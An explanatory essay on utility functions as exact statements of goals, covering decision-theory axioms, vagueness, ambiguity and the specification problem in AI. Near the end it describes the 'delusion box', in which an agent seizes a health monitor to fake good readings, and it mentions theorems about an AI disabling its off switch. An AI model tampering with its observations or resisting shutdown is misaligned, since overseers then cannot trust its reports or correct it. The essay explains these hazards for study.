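# Utility functions as exact statements of goals, and why they are hard to write for a complex world

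## What a utility function is and what it demands of a goal

A utility function assigns one number to every possible outcome, so that an agent prefers whichever option has the higher number on average. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe how a consistent person chooses between risky options. Computer scientists use them, and several related functions, to set a machine's goals.

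The second use requires much more from whoever writes the function. A person who tells a housemate "make me a hot drink if it's cold" can rely on the housemate to judge what counts as cold, whether soup will do, and whether to use up the last of the milk. To write the same wish as a utility function, that person has to give each of those cases a number before the machine starts. A central question in AI safety is how far people can do this for something as complicated as the real world, and the usual starting point is a piece of mathematics from 1944.

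### Outcomes, preferences and gambles

An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, including everything that the agent or its designer cares about. Strictly, "tea" is a proposition, which is the set of all outcomes in which a certain statement is true. It leaves open whether the tea is hot and whether the kettle caught fire. The examples below treat "coffee", "tea" and "nothing" as outcomes by pretending that the drinker cares about nothing else.

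A preference relation compares outcomes in pairs and specifies which is at least as good as the other. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent. If the list of outcomes is finite and the ranking has no gaps or loops, anyone can turn the ranking into numbers by counting up from the bottom. These numbers represent only the order of the outcomes. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if someone ranks tea above coffee above milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

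Ranking the outcomes is not enough when the agent is unsure what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being dry with free hands is worth 10, being dry but carrying an umbrella 5, and being wet 0, then taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

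So the numbers must represent how much better one outcome is than another, and we find that out by asking about gambles. A gamble (decision theorists usually say "lottery") yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' numbers, weighted by those probabilities.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over gambles a utility function can represent. They needed four conditions, or axioms:

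- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, that stays true when the agent faces "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" against "B with probability *p*, otherwise C".
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

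They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent ranks gambles by their expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Any other function that represents the same preferences has the form *a* × *u* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero.

A person might like coffee best, then tea, then nothing. We can arbitrarily assign coffee a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. To find the utility of tea, we ask what chance of coffee, with nothing otherwise, she would find exactly as good as getting tea for sure. Continuity guarantees that she has an answer. If it is 60%, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so tea is also worth 0.6. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) build a utility function for any list of outcomes this way, assigning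 1 to the best outcome, 0 to the worst, and a break-even probability to each of the others.

The number for tea can also be used to work out choices she has not yet been asked to make. Offered tea or a coin flip between coffee and nothing, she should take the tea, since it is worth 0.6 and the flip only 0.5. If every utility *u* is rescaled to 10*u* + 5, coffee becomes 15, nothing 5 and tea 11. The flip is then worth 10, so she should still take the tea. The numbers don't justify saying that tea is "60% as good as coffee", because the ratio on the second scale is 11 to 15. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Rescaling does preserve tea's relative position, six tenths of the way from nothing to coffee.

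The top of the scale can also rise above 1. Suppose she discovers hot chocolate and likes it better than coffee. If she finds a guaranteed coffee exactly as good as an even chance of hot chocolate or nothing, then hot chocolate is worth 2.

### How good the axioms are

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, it will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. It then has A again but less money, even though each swap followed its preferences.

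Continuity looks doubtful when one of the outcomes is terrible, since many people deny that any chance of dying would be worth taking for $10. But the same people accept a small chance of dying when they cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped.

For independence, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use fruit. Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin of the same weight that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Put like that, it's hard to refuse. But the economist Maurice Allais found choices in the 1950s in which many people do refuse it. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

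| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| First choice, risky option | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, safer option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

Many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Yet the two choices differ only in the last column, where the two options within each choice pay the same amount. If *u*($0) is set to zero, the first answer requires 0.34 × *u*($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × *u*($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function on amounts of money fits both answers. A designer with these preferences must either revise them or describe the outcomes more finely, so that "nothing, after turning down a sure thing" counts as a different outcome from "nothing".

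The completeness axiom will cause a designer the most trouble, because it requires ranking even goods as different as literacy and long life.

The theorem also takes probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table, but a robot in a kitchen isn't given the odds. In the comments on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post on an AI safety forum, one reader treats this as a serious limit on the theorem. Another replies that one trusted source of chance, such as a well-tested coin, is enough to work out an agent's other probabilities. If the agent is indifferent between "60% A, 40% B" and "A if it rains, B if it doesn't", it evidently gives rain a probability of 60%. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that, under a longer list of axioms, preferences fix an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. An agent that acts on a utility function also needs beliefs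 about what its actions will lead to, and an error in those beliefs can lead to bad choices even if every utility is right.

Writing down a goal as a utility function is hard mainly because the function must assign a number to every outcome, while a sentence can leave some cases unaddressed. Leaving something out of the function has the same effect as declaring that it doesn't matter. For example, if the author forgets about the kettle, two outcomes that differ only in whether the kettle caught fire get the same number, and the agent is indifferent between them.

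### Goals, rewards and objectives

People often use "goal", "utility function", "reward function" and "objective function" as if they were interchangeable, and a good deal of confusion follows.

An everyday goal, such as "coffee on the desk by nine", is either satisfied or not. The obvious utility function for it assigns 1 to every outcome that satisfies the goal and 0 to the rest, which makes expected utility the probability of success. A robot with that function would accept any amount of broken crockery to raise its chance of success from 98% to 99%. Hardly anyone who wants coffee would want that. They have a fuller ranking in mind, in which late coffee beats no coffee and an intact kitchen counts for something, but the stated goal doesn't determine that ranking. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue more generally that ways of defining goals other than utility functions are usually incomplete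 statements of preference, which can be completed in more than one way.

A reward function gives a number to each step of an agent's activity, and the agent maximises the total. It might give the coffee robot −1 for each minute that passes and +50 for delivery. A utility function over whole histories requires only that preferences satisfy the four axioms. Bowling and colleagues note that one can always define a step's reward as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But calculating such a reward requires a complete memory of the past, and rewards that depend only on the latest step can express fewer preferences.

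"Objective function" is the loosest of these terms and covers any quantity that an algorithm maximises or minimises. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, treat objective, cost, loss and reward functions as roughly equivalent, except that a machine is designed to maximise reward functions and minimise the others. An objective function need not measure outcomes in the world. For a program that labels photographs, it may count the mistakes on a set of training pictures.

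### Describing an agent and instructing one

The theorem starts with an agent whose choices are consistent and derives a numerical function that fits them. Schwarz describes von Neumann's method as applying the rule of expected utility backwards. The rule normally derives a choice from desires and beliefs, but here the observer infers the desires from choices. The agent need not contain the function or calculate with it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, writes only that such an agent "can be viewed as having" a utility function.

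In this descriptive sense, utility functions are easy to construct. A commenter on the forum post remarks that every program behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. We can produce such a function by giving +1 to each step at which the program does what it in fact does, and −1 to anything else. The program maximises the total perfectly, but the function gives us no new information about it.

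A function that summarises many choices with few numbers is less trivial, and researchers have fitted such functions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that these models show consistent preferences when forced to choose between pairs of outcomes, and that larger models are more consistent. In two papers from June 2026, researchers tested how meaningful these preferences are.

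Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven models' choices about countries, religions, animal species and policies. The functions predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The model ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models, judging blind, picked the entry written for the high-ranked outcome as the better one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

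The judges could notice a difference, since entries won 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt simply urged the model to do well. The sponsor's cause could matter too. Entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no cause attached. Fitted preferences may still affect what a model does in other settings, and Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which preferences predicted a model's advice about donations and some of its refusals. But a function that predicts a model's answers to a questionnaire very well can be nearly useless for predicting its effort.

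In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenged this consistency. They took 100 statements from the earlier study, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 rival statements. A model with settled values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Among variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share of seven-version sequences with no reversal ranged from 25.3%, for the smallest model without reasoning, to 74.3%, for the mid-sized model with reasoning. The test is strict, because one small reversal fails the whole sequence. Even so, a function fitted to a fixed list of choices is little help in predicting how a model will value the next item added, which is what a designer has to worry about.

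A function that someone writes in advance and installs in a machine is a specification, a designer's statement of what the system should do. If the machine's behaviour doesn't match the function, the machine has failed, whereas a mismatch with a descriptive function means that the function is wrong and the researcher fits another. "Installed" is meant loosely here, because in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the reward function often belongs to the training process, and the finished system may hold no copy of it.

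### The standard model and the specification problem

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses "standard model" for the way AI researchers have mostly worked since the field began. He summarises it as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." A route planner gets a cost for each road and a test for having arrived, and finds the path with the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learner gets a reward function and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and learns to act in the way that earns the most reward. Russell traces the idea back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as settled. He also finds it outside AI, among control theorists who minimise costs and economists who maximise welfare.

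Russell thinks that the model will fail as machines leave the laboratory, because people have very little chance of stating their objectives "completely and correctly" for the real world. The specification problem is the problem of making what the designer hands over match what the designer wants. Rudner and Toner split it into three levels, using a robot that has to move a mug:

| Level | What it is | The mug |
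|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | What the designer wants | The mug reaches its place in good time, and neither it nor anything else breaks |
| Design specification | What the designer writes down | A formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement |
| Revealed specification | What the system does | Whatever happens when the robot runs |

The levels can differ even when no computer is involved. For example, managers want staff to understand a topic (ideal), so they require everyone to attend a yearly training session (design), and the staff attend but mostly ignore it (revealed).

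Two things can go wrong in the mug case. The formula may leave out part of what the designer wants, so that a robot which satisfies it perfectly still does harm. Or the formula may be fine, but the robot may not have learned to follow it. DeepMind (2022) calls one version of the second failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can happen even when the specification is correct, so writing a better function does not fix it. Rudner and Toner point out that a system that avoids both failures can still be unsafe, because the designer may have wanted something harmful.

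The table's top level, the ideal specification, is also less certain than the table suggests. Rudner and Toner call it "hypothetical", and a designer with Allais's preferences, or with no settled view about how many mugs a minute of her time is worth, has no ideal utility function to write down. To write one, she has to decide things she had not decided before.

### The case for exactness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call rational preferences "a very precise specification of goals and purposes", and value them for grading behaviour. A bare goal only separates success from failure, whereas a utility function compares any two courses of action, including two bad ones. This is useful because machines often can't get the best outcome. A robot that finds the coffee jar empty gets no help from "bring coffee", but the function above ranks certain tea over an even chance of finding coffee elsewhere.

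Exactness also lets people prove things. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show, for example, that if an agent's preferences about the future never depend on its past, then (given some technical conditions) it has an optimal strategy that depends only on the present situation. Such a strategy is much easier to compute. Engineers also routinely verify chip designs before production, which requires a formal statement of what the chip should do.

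A complete utility function also leaves the machine no discretion over what is worth having, though the machine still has to work out the facts. Any argument about values is between people, who can read the numbers before the machine runs and object, for example, that 0.6 is too high for tea. With a vaguer instruction, the machine has to fill the gaps itself, and its owner may find out how only afterwards.

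None of these advantages ensures that the function states the goal correctly. If a designer types 0.06 for tea instead of 0.6, the function is just as exact, settles just as many choices and supports just as many proofs, but the machine will give up a guaranteed cup of tea for a 7% chance of coffee. Russell's list of the standard model's successes includes chess, Go, route-finding and chip verification. In nearly all of these, somebody had defined the outcomes before the programmers started work. The rules of chess determine, for every position, whether the game is over and who has won, but nobody has written rules like that for "a hot drink if it's cold".

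## Giving each statement one meaning

Before a designer can put "a hot drink if it's cold" into a utility function, she has to decide exactly what counts as cold. The argument for this is short:

1. A utility function gives each outcome exactly one number. If an outcome had two numbers, or none, nobody could calculate an expected utility.
2. A statement of a goal enters the function as a proposition, which is a set of outcomes. Under "1 if I have coffee, 0 otherwise", an outcome's number depends on whether it belongs to the coffee set.
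3. So the designer must settle, for every outcome, whether it is inside the set or outside. If some outcomes are only partly inside, she must give the exact degree.

The difficulty is turning a sentence into a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) notes that propositions are presumably never ambiguous, because they are already meanings. A sentence can have several meanings, and somebody must pick one before there is a set of outcomes to score.

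An exact goal doesn't have to be all-or-nothing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* compares two ways of handling the word "tall". The first sets a fixed threshold at 180 cm. The second lets the threshold vary along a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and takes the chance that a man's height exceeds it. If we read that chance as a degree of tallness, a man of 180 cm is tall to degree 0.5 and a man of 185 cm to degree 0.84. The curve is just as exact as the fixed threshold, and whoever uses it has to choose two numbers instead of one, as well as the curve's shape.

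A degree of truth isn't automatically a utility. If a lukewarm cup is hot to degree 0.5 and the designer uses that degree as the cup's utility, the agent will be indifferent between a lukewarm cup for certain and a coin flip between a hot cup and a cold one. Many drinkers would prefer one of these options to the other, and their attitude to the gamble determines the right utility for the lukewarm cup.

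In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski questions the first premise, that complete outcomes are the basic things that have value. Demski thinks an agent never needs to evaluate a complete outcome. In a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an agent assigns values directly to propositions such as "I have coffee", and can keep dividing these into more specific propositions without reaching a complete outcome. The values only have to be consistent with each other. If coffee is hot 90% of the time, and hot coffee is worth 1 and cold coffee 0.3, then "I have coffee" has to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93.

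This means the designer no longer has to score every detail of the universe, but she still has to give each statement one meaning. The sum works only if "coffee" means the same thing throughout. If it sometimes includes a bag of beans, hot cups and cold cups no longer add up to "coffee". A reviewer of Demski's post complains that the framework only hints at a solution, since a complete one would have to explain what language the propositions are in and how the agent revises their values as it learns.

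### Ambiguity, vagueness and context

People call a goal "ambiguous" for several different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

An ambiguous expression has two or more distinct meanings. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and "get coffee" can mean a brewed cup or a bag of beans. The designer can resolve the ambiguity by writing out the meanings and choosing one.

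Some instructions have only one meaning but are underspecified, which means they leave out something important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer who orders filet mignon, which can be cooked or raw, without saying which. The customer will be annoyed if a waiter brings it raw, but not if a butcher does. Such an instruction has no second reading to rule out, so the designer has to notice what it leaves open and find out what the person giving it wants.

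A vague word has borderline cases. Tea at 80°C is hot and tea at 5°C isn't, but at 45°C no fact about tea or about English settles the matter. According to Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, we have to look to logic and mathematics for precise terms. Vague terms lead to the sorites paradox. It starts from the truism that a million grains can make a heap, adds that "heap" has no sharp boundary, and concludes that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, if cooling by a hundredth of a degree never stopped a drink from being hot, tea at 5°C would be hot.

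No utility function is compatible with that "never". If tea at 80°C scores 1 and tea at 5°C scores 0, the score falls by 1 over 7,500 steps of a hundredth of a degree, so at least one step has to lower it by 1/7,500 or more. The designer has to choose where the score drops, whether all at 60°C or gradually over the range.

She might avoid the word "hot" and score the temperature instead. The philosopher Andrew Bacon's general view that it is irrational to care about a vague matter for its own sake would support this. Someone who knows that Harry has exactly 30,000 hairs may still be unsure whether he is bald, but Bacon thinks she should stop caring about the answer once she knows all the precise facts. Spencer (2022) sets out and disputes this view in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, though he finds it plausible for pain. If no precise threshold separates pain from milder discomfort, a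 sensible person cares how much something hurts, not whether it just qualifies as "pain". But Spencer thinks people can reasonably care about truth for its own sake even if truth is vague.

If Bacon is right, a designer can in principle replace every vague word in a goal with precise quantities. Spencer's view implies that this replacement will sometimes lose part of the goal, and that two cases that agree on every precise fact may need different numbers. Each case gets one number on both views, but Bacon and Spencer disagree about which cases a rational person may tell apart.

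Context can also change what a statement means. "I am hungry" expresses a different proposition for each speaker, although "I" isn't ambiguous. *Purpose of meaning*, on David Chapman's website Meaningness, uses a story from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and a companion says yes. Asked where, the companion says, "In the cells of the eggplant." This answer is useless and irritating to someone who just wants a drink. It is very good news if the two are lost in the desert and have found an eggplant bush growing in an abandoned refrigerator, and it is a helpful warning in a biochemistry lab if the questioner wants to store a chemical that traces of water would ruin.

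Chapman argues that the helpful answer depends on what the questioner is trying to do, so distinguishing "water" the drink from "water" the chemical is not enough. Someone who wants a drink may be happy with a "yes" that turns out to refer to weak lemonade, which fits neither sense. Chapman also thinks that nobody can list all the circumstances that might matter, and that interpretation has no general method. A designer would then need a rule that gives a meaning in any situation, which is much more than a choice between readings. Nobody has written down such a rule, although people usually interpret each other correctly and language models now do a good deal of this too.

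Chapman adds in *Rationalism's responses to trouble*, also on Meaningness, that some of the indefiniteness is in the world, not in our language. A rotting eggplant gradually becomes something else, and no better vocabulary or measurement will reveal the moment when it stops being an eggplant. Someone writing a utility function faces the same practical problem as with hot tea, because the score has to change somewhere along the way.

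Context-dependent meaning is different from a context-dependent wish. If someone wants coffee only on cold days, the wish changes with the weather, but "coffee" always means the same thing. Words whose meaning depends on context are often vague too. Barbara Partee (1995), quoted in a Stanford linguistics handout, suggests that almost every predicate is both vague and context-dependent to some degree.

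### Five ways to install a goal about coffee

Suppose that a designer doesn't mind whether the goal is wise and just wants to install "1 if I have coffee, 0 otherwise". A contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong called mlogan asks how anyone could do even that, in *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* The post considers five routes and finds fault with each:

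- The designer could define "having coffee" by the positions and properties of atoms. mlogan can't see how to begin on a definition that isn't obviously stupid, and compares it to defining "cat" by a formula about pixels. Anyone who could write that formula wouldn't need AI to recognise cats.
- The machine could try things while the designer tells it each time whether she has coffee. mlogan sets this aside, because a function that emerges from feedback is not one that somebody specified beforehand.
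- The designer could teach the machine English and say "bring me coffee". But then the machine must already have the goal of turning people's sentences into utility functions and maximising them. That goal looks harder to formalise than coffee.
- The designer could teach the machine to work with formal systems and type in a formal version of the goal. This has the same problem, and it also assumes that she can formalise "I have coffee", which is what she was trying to do.
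- She could point out that a human being could slavishly pursue coffee, so such agents are possible. mlogan answers that this person would either have to formalise the goal or rely on intuition about what counts as having coffee. Someone relying on intuition is not maximising a formal function chosen in advance.

mlogan makes an exception for goals that are themselves about formal systems, such as winning at Go or proving a theorem.

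One reader replied that most of the difficulty of AI alignment lies in giving an AI formal preferences that relate to the real world. The reader thought writing a utility function might still make sense if some simple function captured most of what is valuable, or if the designer defined the function indirectly, by reference to a process for working out what people value.

Another reader thought that people install goals all the time. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, finds winning moves though it probably has no concept of winning, and an ordinary program that inserts a record into a database specifies that goal very exactly. mlogan answered that both examples are about formal systems, and that we can't yet specify even a bad real-world goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The other reader agreed that the goals we can specify exactly tend to belong to systems with little power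 to do anything we didn't ask for.

The comparison with cats supports a weaker conclusion than mlogan's. Nobody wrote a formula for cats by hand, but researchers trained neural networks on labelled pictures, and a trained network is a formula of that kind, which gives every possible picture exactly one score. So a machine can contain an exact function that has to do with real cats, or real coffee, without anyone having written it out. What the designer lacks is advance knowledge of which pictures will score highly. (She also has a function of pictures, when she wanted a function of outcomes.)

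mlogan's main worry is about research that proves theorems about utility functions, for instance about whether an AI would disable its own off switch. If nobody can install a chosen function, mlogan argues, these theorems have no application. That goes too far, because a theorem about every agent that maximises some utility function would cover an agent that had learned its function, as long as it really did maximise it. But nobody could use such a theorem to show that the function is about coffee.

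### Whether statements can be partly true

The second route to an exact function might be to accept that ordinary statements are inexact and build that inexactness into the mathematics. Three AI researchers debated how to do this on LessWrong in 2024. They were discussing belief, but their points about the meaning of statements apply equally to goals.

Richard Ngo argued that truth comes in degrees. If he says that a grocery store is 500 metres away, his statement is probably roughly but not exactly true. He also argued that we should judge whole models of the world instead of single statements, because rewording a statement in logically equivalent terms can greatly change how true it seems. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true. It means that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, but the claim sounds ridiculous when worded that way because it rules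 out mountains.

Degrees of truth are awkward to use as scores if two equivalent wordings of a goal can have different degrees of truth in the same outcome, because that outcome then gets two scores. Ngo avoids the problem by assigning degrees of truth to models, but he admits that he can't yet define them.

John Wentworth thought that a single degree of truth leaves out the interesting information. People choose between several interpretations of "large" or "water" according to context, and a score of 0.7 doesn't identify any of them. For the grocery store, the useful quantity is the size of the error in metres. Wentworth prefers to treat the meaning of a sentence as an unknown in a probabilistic model, and the listener gathers evidence about it. He and David Lorell develop this idea in *Towards a less bullshit model of semantics*, where a listener turns words into values of variables in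 the listener's own model of the world.

Ngo replied that there may be no exact meaning to find. Suppose a friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Does that include a future in which our descendants have engineered themselves into another species, or one in which everybody is frozen and awaiting revival? If the friend has never thought about these cases, even a complete description of her brain wouldn't settle what she meant.

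Wentworth accepted this and said that probability theory can handle it. A variable in a model can stay uncertain even after the agent has observed everything observable. In his example, a simple model of a gas, temperature sets how widely the particles' velocities vary. Someone who knows every particle's velocity can estimate the temperature very closely but never exactly. With 200 velocity measurements the remaining uncertainty is about 10%, and with 20,000 it is about 1%. If those particles are the whole world, no further observation can remove that uncertainty.

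Demski agreed with Ngo that degrees of truth are a step in the right direction, but thought that people can in principle restate what they mean without relying on context. For example, someone who asks about water in the fridge means something like a container of fairly pure water that is easy to drink. On this view, context-dependent speech is a code for communicating thoughts from an inner language in which each statement has a fixed meaning.

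Demski's argument for degrees of truth comes from logic. "This sentence is false" leads to a contradiction whether it is taken as true or false. But if a sentence with truth value *v* is false to degree 1 − *v*, the paradoxical sentence must satisfy *v* = 1 − *v*, so its truth value is ½. Handling further paradoxes requires the whole range from 0 to 1. Household goals rarely refer to their own truth, so a designer may get more use from Demski's other suggestion, that statements have fixed degrees of truth and context determines how high a degree is high enough. A cup that is hot to degree 0.6 might count as hot at a picnic but not in a café.

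That suggestion doesn't cover the refrigerator example. A thirsty person would count a sealed bottle of water as water far more readily than an eggplant, while the chemist worried about vapour would count the eggplant and mostly disregard the sealed bottle. Because the order reverses, no single scale with a movable threshold fits both people. Demski acknowledges other kinds of context-dependence and hopes to represent them indirectly.

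Another participant wondered why nobody had suggested asking people to replace their vague words with clearer ones. The replacements will be a bit vague too, but we only need to reduce vagueness until it no longer affects an important decision. That is good advice for a conversation, where either person can ask when a hard case comes up, but someone writing a utility function has to guess in advance which hard cases the machine will meet.

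### Averaging over the readings

Wentworth's approach suggests that an agent can handle an ambiguous goal by giving each possible meaning a probability and choosing the action with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks "get coffee" has a 70% chance of meaning a brewed cup and a 30% chance of meaning beans. The right item scores 1 and the wrong one 0, so bringing a cup averages 0.7 and bringing beans averages 0.3. If the agent asks first, it can bring the right item, but the delay lowers the score to 0.9. Asking first is still the best choice.

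| Action | Score if she meant a cup (70%) | Score if she meant beans (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brew a cup | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Buy beans | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Asking the owner has the highest expected utility, though nobody gave the agent a separate rule about checking. That would change if the agent became more than 90% sure of either reading.

But the owner's answer has to be able to change the probabilities. If the designer fixed them at 70% and 30%, a brewed cup would score 0.7 whatever the owner said. Asking and then brewing would score 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the agent would brew without asking. The designer therefore has to specify both the starting probabilities and what counts as evidence about the meaning.

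A worse problem appears if the agent can't ask. If we multiply every score under the beans reading by 10, buying beans averages 0.3 × 10 = 3, against 0.7 for brewing, so the agent switches to buying beans. Any multiplier above about 2.3 has the same effect. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the unit of a utility function open, so the multiplication changes no preference within the beans reading, and neither reading determines which multiplier is right.

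Running both scales from 0 to 1 implicitly assumes that the two possible mistakes are equally bad. An owner opening a café tomorrow might find a missing bag of beans far worse than a missing cup. She could make the comparison if asked, but it isn't part of the meaning of "get coffee".

Once the designer has fixed the probabilities and the units, the average is an exact utility function that assigns 0.7 to a cup and 0.3 to beans. She has avoided choosing one meaning for "coffee" by choosing exact weights and scales for several. She also has to list the readings. If the owner meant a jar of instant coffee and nobody thought of that, that reading gets no weight. Where no answer could settle the meaning, as in Ngo's extinction example, the agent will go on averaging indefinitely and may use resources on readings that nobody would endorse. That might be acceptable compared with relying on a single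 reading that could be wrong, but the potential waste grows with the resources the agent controls.

### Whether anyone can specify "harm" completely

Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that for some concepts no repair can ever be complete. The paper's main theorem compares two quantities from information theory. For a case drawn at random, the entropy, H(O), measures the uncertainty about whether it is harmful, and equals 1 bit if half the cases are harmful. The mutual information, I(O;I), measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is that I(O;I) is always less than H(O) if the true classification is "external" to the specification.

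In a proof sketch, Young argues that a complete specification is impossible. Since the true classification is external, it contains information that the specification lacks. But a complete specification would fully determine the true classification, so it couldn't lack any of that information.

If "external" means "containing information that the specification lacks", the theorem assumes its conclusion, because the missing information is the gap between H(O) and I(O;I). If it means only that somebody else decides what is harmful, the first step is false. Suppose a hospital committee reviews four treatments and rules that two are harmful, so the entropy is 1 bit. If a programmer copies the four rulings into the specification, it provides the full 1 bit, even though the committee is outside the program.

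Young also defines "semantic entropy", which measures uncertainty about what a word means. If "get coffee" has two possible readings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, its semantic entropy is about 0.88 bits. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment when semantic entropy is above zero, reasoning that the true classification is then uncertain, so no specification can fully capture it. But uncertainty about an answer doesn't prevent a specification from capturing it. A coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a slip of paper with "heads" on it can record the result completely. In the coffee example, one answer from the owner reduces the entropy from 0.88 bits to zero.

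Young proposes measuring the gap by having people label 1,000 cases of medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. If their disagreement gives an entropy of 0.8 bits and a system captures 0.4, the system falls 0.4 bits short. This would show only that one system is incomplete, a much weaker result than the theorem. Disagreement is also the wrong thing to measure. If everybody agreed about all 1,000 cases and half of them were harmful, H(O) would still be 1 bit.

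The paper's examples are more persuasive than its theorem. Chemotherapy can be harmful for one patient and right for another, and people come to recognise kinds of harm, such as emotional harm, that earlier rules left out. Any general list of harms written today would very likely miss something. That is enough to support Young's practical advice to build systems that act cautiously where their specification may be wrong.

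The triage example raises a different difficulty, because there may be no correct answer for a specification to capture. A medic can treat five people with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, and "minimise harm" could mean reducing the total harm or protecting whoever is worst off. A hospital can still adopt an exact rule for such cases, but it then makes a moral decision that the word "harm" left open.

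## Tying the words to the agent's model of the world

Even when a designer has decided exactly what "John Smith is healthy" means, the agent can't check directly whether it is true. The agent receives observations, such as camera images and test results, and uses them to build a world model, an internal account of what exists and how it changes. It can calculate utility only from these, so the designer must tie her words to the observations or to some part of the model.

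Observations are the simpler choice, but an agent can tamper with them. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others, and argued that an agent whose reward depends on what it observes will use the box. For example, if the function gives 1 whenever a monitor shows healthy readings for John Smith, the agent does best by taking control of the monitor. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, therefore proposed tying the function to the agent's model of the world.

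### Computing utility inside a learned model

Hibbard's agent works in three steps:

1. It acts and observes for a training period, then picks the model that best explains the record. A candidate model scores well if it makes the observations probable and if it is short. Each extra bit of length halves the model's starting probability.
2. A matching procedure searches the model for a structure that fits the designer's specification. For John Smith, the specification might include his name and address, a physical description and some photographs.
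3. The agent computes utility from the matched structure. It is usually unsure of the structure's state, so it uses the expected utility, which here is the model's probability that John Smith is healthy.

Hibbard tests the idea on an environment with three on/off variables, two of which the agent can see. The agent scores 1 whenever its action equals "the environment variable that is not observed". The visible variables repeat in a seven-step cycle, but two on/off variables have only four combinations, so the agent can infer a third. The specification then matches that third variable. The agent could overwrite its own observations, but it would then lose track of the hidden variable and guess it less accurately. In a second example, an agent that keeps watching averages 0.875 per step, while one that deludes itself averages 0.5.

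Hibbard gives these as examples and doesn't claim a general proof. The incentive to keep observing also depends on the environment being partly unpredictable. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model has no further use for observations.

How much of this a designer can use depends on what she knows at the start:

- If she knows the environment completely, as in chess, she can write the model herself and define the function on it.
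- If she knows something about the environment but it is too complex to program, she has to write a specification and rely on the matching. Hibbard puts the physical world here.
- If she knows nothing about it, she can't write a specification at all. Hibbard doubts that a function of observations would help, because choosing a good one also takes knowledge.

The matching can fail because nothing in the model fits the specification, or because several things do. If nothing fits, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning in case a match appears later. Hibbard also expects matches to change as the agent learns more. He assumes a matching algorithm exists and leaves its details to others. He also assumes designers will know enough about the world to write specifications that work.

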